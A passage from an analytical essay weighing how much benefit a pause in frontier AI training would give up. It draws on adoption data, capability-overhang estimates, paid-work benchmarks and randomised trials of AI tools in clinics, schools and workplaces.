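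Later figures undermine that inference. Tech.eu (October 2025), in "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman", reported a fourfold increase on that figure, and OpenAI (September 2026), in "DevDay 2026 Recap", put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. That is about one person in seven, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, and few products have spread as widely in so short a time.

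Their distinction between having users and being used well holds up better. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. A survey from August 2024 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 per cent within three. But most people seldom used AI, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Computers were also expensive, so a person who bought one probably had a serious use in mind. AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured in hours of use, at least up to 2024.

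A reader commenting on the AI as Normal Technology essay accepts most of the criticism of the chart but objects that AI companies' revenue has grown about as fast as any in history. This seems a stronger objection than one based on user numbers, because firms don't usually keep paying for software that nobody uses. However, revenue doesn't show how much firms gain from the software.

An AI agent might do some of the adapting itself, which has no close parallel in the history of electricity. Second Thoughts raises this as a likely reply from people who expect fast change. On this view, earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise around them, but a sufficiently flexible AI could fit itself to the job as it is. It could read the manuals, write software to connect two old databases, and use screens designed for people. If this works, it would remove much of what delayed AT&T before 1919.

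The evidence so far is mixed. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still count the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The length of the prompt suggests that specifying what the work requires will remain slow, because in most organisations much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads.

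Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects to the whole framework. He thinks the main question is whether AI will improve itself, because a much more capable AI could change how fast everything else moves. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the two sides are talking past each other. They say self-improvement would not help, because the limits on AI's effects mostly lie outside the AI. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near that. Amodei's account of models helping to build their successors makes the concession more important than it was then. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be right, but it is not evidence against the essay's thesis.

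### Which lags would a better model shorten?

More capable models would shorten some of these delays considerably and others hardly at all.

| Cause of delay | Example | Would a more capable model shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| The technology fails too often, or pays only for large users | Epic's sepsis tool; small telephone exchanges | Yes, probably a lot |
| Connecting it to existing systems takes much skilled work | Billing and equipment built around AT&T's operators | Yes, if agents can do the work |
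| Users don't know what it can do | "Thinking" models in ChatGPT | A little, but better product design may do more |
| Firms must reorganise | Electrified factories | Not much, except where new firms replace old ones |
| Laws, liability and safety testing | Hospitals; air traffic control | Hardly |

The third row favours the claim. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of such models rose dramatically. A company could make a similar change during a pause. The first row counts most against the claim, because a pause would delay the improvement that would let cautious users begin. Even for these users, greater capability may not be enough. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, whose authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, that finds agents' reliability lags behind their accuracy and recommends measuring the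 two separately.

The historical cases all show only how long people took to adopt a technology for the first time. For a pause, it also matters a great deal how quickly users can move to a better version. A firm that has already reorganised around one AI model can often replace it with a better one quickly, much as a factory with a motor on every machine could fit better motors without being rebuilt. A new model may therefore replace its predecessor within weeks, even if the predecessor took ten years to spread.

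The worked example assumed that every new generation had to start from nothing. If each generation were instead used as widely as existing models from the year after its release, the new generations would yield 230 units over the five years rather than 100. The existing models would still yield 185, so the pause would keep only 45 per cent of the benefit while it lasts, down from 65. The original assumption is closer for a hospital that has to validate every new version on its own patients, while the new one is closer for a software company that can switch models by editing a line in a settings file.

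## How much of what deployed models can do goes unused?

In the worked example, people began with 19 per cent of the benefit that existing models could provide. That number was invented, and nobody has a real one. Calculating one would require knowing what the models can do, how much of that people use, and what the unused part would be worth. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published estimates of the capability overhang, but each measured something narrower.

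### Anthropic's observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared the tasks that a language model could speed up with the tasks for which people already use Claude. They used a database of tasks in about 800 American occupations, with a score for each task from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 if neither would be enough. Massenkoff and McCrory averaged these scores, giving more weight to tasks that take up more working time and to occupations that employ more people. This average, the theoretical share, is 94 per cent for computing and mathematics jobs and 90 per cent for office and administrative ones.

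The observed share comes from records of how people use Claude. A task counts as covered if a model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that people hand over completely count fully, and tasks they work through with Claude count half. The observed share for computing and mathematics jobs is 33 per cent. The highest share of any occupation is 75 per cent, for computer programmers. The share is zero for about 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

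The method doesn't support subtracting 33 from 94 and concluding that roughly two thirds of the benefit goes unused. If people in these jobs used Claude for every feasible task, but always as a collaborator, the observed share would still be only about half. Massenkoff and McCrory gave delegation more weight than assistance because it matters more for predicting job losses, but someone counting benefits would want to include assistance in full. Their data also cover only Claude, so work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini looks like unused potential. Both choices make the gap look too wide. The feasibility scores make it look too narrow, because they describe what language models seemed able to do in early 2023, and current models can do far more.

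The bigger problem is that a speed-up score doesn't show whether the result would be good enough, how long a person would need to check it, or whether anyone would gain much from having it sooner. Eloundou's team gave the top score to authorising drug refills, yet Massenkoff and McCrory have never observed Claude doing it. The possible reasons they give for such gaps include weak models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks, but we can't tell from the two shares which of these matters most.

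Cost can also leave a large gap between what a machine can do and what it is worth using for. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Workers could not close that gap by learning to use robots. Robots are an extreme case because language models are far cheaper, but price limits the use of language models too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

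The scores seem to identify roughly the right tasks, since 97 per cent of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory observed was on tasks with a score above zero. They are useful for showing where people might use a model, but much less useful for estimating what that use would be worth.

### OpenAI's heavy users

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures how far typical users of AI tools fall short of heavy users, although it sets out to show how far they fall short of what the tools can do. It counts reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a "thinking" model generates before it answers. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's own employees average 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. The paper also reports that among active users of ChatGPT's version for large companies,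 19 per cent have never used data analysis, 14 per cent reasoning and 12 per cent search.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the overhang more ambitiously, as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people capture from them. Token counts don't measure that value, because a heavy user may simply have harder problems, and someone who asks for a recipe twice a week may already be getting everything they want. Use of almost any product is uneven. A public library's keenest borrowers presumably take out many times as many books as the median member, but that doesn't mean the median member is missing most of the library's benefit.

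OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This is somewhat better evidence, but the people with the most to gain from a feature are also the most likely to use it. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI's figures don't establish a causal link between use and productivity. Some of the 19 per cent may have no data to analyse, and countries that appear to lag may be using other companies' models.

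The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. He suspects that talk of a capability gap lets OpenAI avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. That seems harsh for a product with more than a billion weekly users, but he is right that people sometimes ignore a tool because it isn't very useful to them. OpenAI's method would count every such case as overhang.

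Both companies benefit if people believe the gap exists. OpenAI's report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that sells its services to governments. The programme's head, the former British chancellor George Osborne, warns that countries slow to use AI could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse (Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*). Massenkoff and McCrory don't promote a programme like this, and much of their paper concerns possible harm to workers. But Anthropic, which sells Claude, still benefits if customers and investors think most of its market remains open.

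### What surveys of use add

Surveys by outsiders are less affected by this conflict of interest, though they measure capability even less directly. In Gallup's surveys, far more American employees use AI at work occasionally than every day. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only a minority of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. Potts (2026), in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, writes that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has also found less adoption at work than the industry's claims would suggest.

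Companies and employees could clearly use AI more, but surveys like these are cruder than they look. When the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, a corner shop's answer counts as much as a bank's. McKinsey's figure would stay the same if every company already profiting from AI tripled those profits. None of these surveys shows why the other companies and employees use AI so little.

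### Slow users or weak models?

In 2025, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken said on a podcast that existing algorithms were enough to automate most white-collar work if developers collected enough of the right data for each job. If they were right, a pause that still allowed training for particular jobs would leave a very large benefit available, but people would have to gather the data and train the systems before deploying them.

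The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed them both, disagreed. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for editing his podcast. The models managed about five out of ten on simple language tasks that should have suited them, and they never got better. A human assistant may also start badly, but learns from mistakes and picks up the employer's preferences. A model could do some of this within a session, but lost it all when the session ended. Patel concluded that large companies were slow to transform their work with AI because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their management was stodgy. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) adds that developers were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or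 Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up too early. His *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* argues that models frozen at the level of mid-2025 would still have been transformative, because people would gradually have built their work around what the models could do. Employers and schools spend years training a doctor, and hardly anyone had put comparable effort into preparing an AI system for a single job. That effort didn't make sense while a much better model might soon arrive, but Mowshowitz argues that it would become worthwhile if progress stalled.

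This is a good reason to expect existing models to spread faster during a pause than without one. The worked example didn't account for that. How much faster would depend on the kind of pause. Some of the effort Mowshowitz has in mind is writing software and instructions, which any pause would permit, but some is further training for particular jobs, which an inference-only pause would stop.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agreed with parts of both positions. He doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought 2025 models failed at most useful tasks because they were confused or bad at working on their own, and that difficulty learning on the job was the obstacle in only some cases. He suggested that Patel's podcast tools might have needed only some extra training that no company yet offered in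 an easy-to-use form.

Since then, Patel has changed his mind about the future of AI but not about the models that already exist. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Together, these views count against the claim that a pause would sacrifice little, because Patel now thinks that models able to do most people's jobs are close, and that the ones a pause would preserve can't do them.

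### Tests of paid work

If a model fails at paid work when researchers give it all the tools it needs and a fair budget, slow adoption can't be the reason. Several groups now run such tests. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, OpenAI's test of common office tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI run the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, and published new results in July 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the work of their colleagues at the research group Epoch AI (*We tried to automate Epoch*).

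| Test | The work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average | Judges preferred GPT-5.4's work to a professional's, or called it a tie, in 83% of cases (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, which took a professional about 25 hours on average | Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's in 15.8% of projects (July 2026) |
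| Epoch's own work | 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average (October 2026) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably give such different results because they test different kinds of work. Many projects in the index involve 3D design, architecture or video, and an agent has to operate professional graphics software to do them well. The Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use to be agents' weakest skill still. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

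The best score on the index was 2.5 per cent at launch, and Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent less than a year later. Some of that rise came from better scaffolding, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work, and developers could have made those improvements during a pause. The new model clearly mattered too. Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 8.3 per cent with the same scaffolding, although its budget was smaller because it costs less to run. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so 15.8 per cent is probably an underestimate of what a pause starting now would preserve.

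Even the projects that AI can do may not amount to much unused benefit. The 240 projects were worth a little over $140,000 in total, or about $580 each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Suppose a client tried Fable 5 first on every project and hired a professional whenever it failed. If the model did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, the client would save an average of $92 a project in fees. But the model could cost up to $150 a project, the limit in the test, and someone would still have to check its work, so a sensible client might well not try it unless they could tell in advance which projects would succeed. A lower price or a somewhat higher success rate would change that.

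Epoch's results show that work can be mostly right and still unusable. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues write that their organisation would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models had not met the standard for employees either.

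Real jobs are probably harder than any of these tests. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning that it comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

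Together, these tests are fairly strong evidence that existing models, as they stand, can't do most white-collar jobs unaided. They don't refute Douglas and Bricken, who assumed further training on data from each job. They are much weaker evidence against an overhang in assisted work. A draft that meets 65 per cent of the requirements may save a competent person hours, and trials of people working with AI measure that benefit better.

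### Does use jump when a better model appears?

If weak models are the main obstacle to wider use, use should jump soon after a better model appears, especially for tasks at which the old one failed. If the main obstacle is that users are slow to adapt, use of an unchanged model should keep rising for years as people learn and firms reorganise, and a new release should make little difference. AI companies could test this most cleanly by keeping some customers on an old model, giving others the new one, and following both groups for a year, but they don't appear to have published such an experiment.

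The closest evidence is from a small pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. So a better model can help people a great deal before they or their employers have time to reorganise. But the study covered a single, well-defined task in AI research, where the newest models are particularly strong, and it measured speed rather than how much people chose to use the model.

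Use of AI inside the AI companies has jumped. Patel's November essay cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier. Over a single summer, the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000. These people were not beginners, so slow learning does not easily explain the rise. Better models are a likelier cause, though both companies were also building new tools for their staff and had good reason to encourage their use.

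In the wider economy, by contrast, Potts reported in September 2026 that AI use at work still fell short of the industry's claims, even though models had improved greatly that year. This fits the view that users are slow to adopt AI, but it also fits Patel's view if the new models were still not good enough to take over much of the work.

Both explanations are probably right about different work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage appears on long, difficult or complex tasks. People who want help with an email or a spreadsheet would therefore lose little if the next model never came, and many of them could still get more out of the one they have.

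For harder work, a small improvement can matter a great deal if it makes a model's output good enough for people to accept. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

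## What have trials shown existing models can deliver?

GDPval and similar tests measure what a model can do alone, but wider use of existing models would mostly mean people working or studying with a model's help. The best guide to the effects of that help is trials in which researchers give a model to some people and not to others. These trials have taken place in clinics, schools and workplaces, and nearly all used models that were well out of date by December 2026.

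### Clinics

The best-studied medical assistant built on a general model is AI Consult, which belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. It runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the patient may be in danger, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

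In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Doctors who didn't know which visits had involved the tool graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, which meant about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

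However, the doctors were grading the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. Two doctors who graded the same visit agreed about errors only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

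*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. There, 21 health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan of care for each, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then saw the same patient and later graded both versions, for most patients without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, and nearly all the workers found the advice helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave no sign that the revised plans caught more disease.

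The workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the doctor's plan.

Fewer documented errors may not mean that patients do better, and a second trial at Penda measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool still ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the rest. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Experts again rated the AI group's notes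 and treatment plans more highly, but the two groups prescribed antibiotics and treated high blood pressure about equally well.

This result is weaker evidence against the tool than it looks. If treatment failures had fallen by 13 per cent, as treatment errors did in the first study, the AI group would have had about 12 fewer failures among 4,700 patients, a difference that chance could easily hide. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. The model cost four cents a patient. If the best estimate is right, Penda would pay about $8 in model fees for each failure prevented, though the true benefit could be zero.

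Experts rated 92 per cent of a sample of the tool's red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter, and the experts thought the officers' decision unjustified 72 per cent of the time.

Patients who consult a model without a clinician may get even less from it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the models were given the full description directly, they named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than the comparison group. Many left out important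 details or missed the right answer when the model gave it.

### Schools and universities

Three large trials of AI tutors that reported in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, describes one in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low ran one in Tennessee (*One Click Away*), and Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran one at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Education researchers usually state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

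| Place and length | Students | Tutor | How much they used it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 1,763 in junior secondary school | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | +0.26 SD in maths |
| Tennessee, two school years | Pupils who were behind in maths, in 18 middle schools | Khanmigo, launched with GPT-4 | The median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in maths |
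| Maryland, one term | 2,379 undergraduates | An assistant built on GPT-4o | About 15% used it at least once | −0.37 SD in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |

Most of the difference probably comes from how the students came to use the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers built half of each week's maths lessons around Gemini. They introduced the topic, had pupils work through it in pairs with the model, led a discussion and summed up, so pupils could hardly avoid taking part. Qualified teachers are also scarce there, so Gemini may have added more than it would in a better-staffed school. Teachers in the comparison classes received the same one-day training, but their pupils didn't get the devices or the new kind of lesson, and the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the model. The estimate is also imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

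In Tennessee, pupils could open Khanmigo, an AI tutor, with one click while they practised on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. The median pupil wrote to the tutor in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble what Khan Academy achieves without AI, and most comparison groups were using other practice software, so the trial is weak evidence of what Khanmigo itself contributed. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way.

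Khanmigo mostly waited for pupils to write first, whereas a good human tutor would notice that a pupil was stuck and start talking. Developers could change that without training a new model, though it may take more than a small adjustment. When Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, pupils wrote to the tutor no more than before.

The Maryland result is hard to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that so few students used the assistant that one would expect almost no effect. If the whole loss had come through the 15 per cent who tried it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a typical student to the bottom of the class. Perhaps the 15 instructors given the assistant happened to grade more harshly or teach worse than the other 15. An official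 AI assistant might also have encouraged students to lean on ChatGPT, whose use the trial did not control. The trial also barely tested tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer.

A trial in Chile distinguishes more clearly between having access to AI and using it well. Econometrics students at a selective university had an AI assistant made for their course. Emails encouraging some of them to use it before the midterm did not improve their results. Before the final exam, other emails explained how to use it as a tutor by asking it to go step by step, set practice questions and look for mistakes in the student's reasoning. These emails raised exam results by 0.22 standard deviations, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*.

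AI tools also seem to work well when teachers design them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD on exams that students mostly sat on paper under supervision. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona maths programme, also studied by Liu, in which teachers chose the problems that pupils solved with an AI tutor. The half of the 6,000 pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used the tutor less. The study did not assign pupils at random, so the regular users may just have been more motivated.

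It is less clear how tightly a school should restrict the model. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had used unrestricted GPT-4 did worse on a later exam without it, while those who had used a version that behaved like a tutor did not. But Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that 334 university students learned more with an AI tutor, and learned the most when they could use it from the start without having to read on their own first. Those students had a reward that depended on the exam, which may be why they used the tutor to learn the material instead of letting it do the work.

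### Office work

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. The assistant used a GPT-3-generation model, older than ChatGPT, that was further trained on customer-service conversations. The company gave different agents the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting, though the company did not randomise access. Agents with the tool resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced agents gained about twice as much as the average, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

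A model much weaker than today's produced a solid gain in a common job. The case was favourable because customers' questions recur and the assistant could learn from how the best agents had answered them.

METR tested a much harder case, with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. It took 246 tasks from their to-do lists and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. With early-2025 tools, the programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They knew their own code extremely well, and checking and correcting the model's work took more time than the model saved them.

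METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. This time AI appeared to speed up the ten returning programmers by 18 per cent and the 47 newcomers by 4 per cent. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many programmers declined to join a study that would make them work without AI. Those who declined probably benefit most from AI, so the true gain is likely to be larger. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

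These trials give more reason to doubt the survey answers from enthusiastic users discussed in the previous section. The programmers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI had helped them. The health workers in Kano liked the AI's advice, but doctors who had seen the patients judged that it improved the workers' plans little or not at all.

### How much came from the model?

Penda's first study is the most useful here because the model stayed the same while nearly everything around it changed. In the first month, clinicians had some training but no coaching, and Penda was still fixing problems such as slow responses. Treatment errors fell by 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. Over the following seven weeks, errors were 13 per cent lower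 than in the comparison group. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. The uncertainty ranges of the two error estimates overlap, and the faster tool may account for some of the improvement, so coaching may have reduced errors by less than the difference between the estimates. Still, the fall in unresolved alerts shows that clinicians were acting on the same model's advice far more often.

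Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Before that, Penda had a simple reminder system without AI. Adherence to national treatment guidelines rose from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year of its introduction, though other quality work was going on at the same time. Much simpler software seems able to provide some of what AI might do for badly stretched clinics.

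We can't credit a fixed share of these results to the model, because coaching clinicians to heed alerts is useless if the alerts are bad. But for a given model, the work around it can decide whether a trial finds any effect, as it did in Chile. That helps the case for a pause, since coaching, lesson design and better software could all continue even under an inference-only pause. It also means that the successful trials tend to overstate the benefits of ordinary use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, describes a British trial with 165 pupils in which an expert tutor vetted the model's messages. Few schools could pay for that. If a ministry bought a million licences and did little else, I would expect results closer to Tennessee's than to Sierra Leone's.

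### Scale, time and newer models

Trials compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they can't show what happens once everybody has it. Support agents who resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour might give customers quicker answers, or their employer might hire fewer of them. A country introducing a tool in its schools would also need far more coaches and willing head teachers than a trial does.

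Most of the follow-up periods are short, such as 14 days for Penda's patients and eight weeks for the pupils in Sierra Leone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who had used AI to study a new topic scored 0.27 SD higher on a test without it, and that the gain was still there a week later. That doesn't show what ten years of schooling with AI would do. There is a little evidence against the fear that people will stop thinking for themselves. Over 11 weeks, the share of visits in which Penda's clinicians triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes that trigger alerts.

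Few trials test whether a newer model would have done better, which is the question that matters most for a pause. The pupils in Sierra Leone switched from one Gemini model to the next partway through, but the trial was not designed to compare the two. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to different AI tutors, human tutors or no tutoring, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent learning gains for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. That suggests existing models can do this kind of teaching well when students use them.

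A better model would probably have helped Penda less than better use of the one it had, since experts already approved of most of the serious alerts. Penda also valued speed over depth, because advice that arrives after the patient has left for the pharmacy does little good. It is less clear how much a better model would have helped in Kano. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's, so missing information was not the whole problem. A stronger model might have done noticeably better.

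Newer models seem to have made the most difference in programming. METR first found that AI slowed programmers down, but within about a year it was struggling to find programmers who would work without it. Some of that change may be due to practice and better software around the models, but a pause in early 2025 would have left these programmers with tools that, on METR's evidence, were slowing them down.

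## How much better could a frozen model get without new frontier training?

Penda's clinics got better results from an unchanged model by coaching the people who used it. Engineers can improve an unchanged model's results by giving it tools, more time or several attempts at a task. If a pause allows post-training, they can also train the model a little further. The five-year example left out these gains because it fixed what existing models could provide at 100 units a year.

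Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that such gains might be large, and a unit for measuring them, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each method, they asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. A web browser, for example, has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if a model using it does as well on a test as a model without one that was trained with five times as much compute. Most of the methods they reviewed scored above 5 and some above 20. Any extra training usually took less than 1 per cent of the original compute, though some methods made each answer 100 times more expensive to produce.

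In one case, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy trained to judge solutions picked the best. This beat a single answer from a version that had taken 26 times as much compute to train. Training the judge took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but producing each answer then took about 200 times as much compute as before.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they warn that researchers tend to report the tests on which their own method does best. A method that improves a model's results on maths problems as much as 26 times the training compute would is also much less useful than actually using that compute, which would improve the model at nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when people combine several methods. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into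 their products, so a model frozen in December 2026 would already include many of the gains the paper counted in 2023.

### Ways to improve a fixed model

Suppose a company wants to know why its monthly sales report shows the wrong total. A model without tools can only guess from what someone pastes in. With tools, it can query the database and run the code that produces the report. Scaffolding is software that runs these steps in a loop. The model acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, and the software summarises earlier steps when the record grows too long.

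The company can then spend more on inference. It can let the model reason for longer, or run it fifty times and keep a version whose total matches the bank's records. It can also give copies of the model different jobs. In Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind (2026), one part proposes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third repairs them. Extra copies add little if they all make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites studies in which a team's results depended on both the number and the diversity of its agents.

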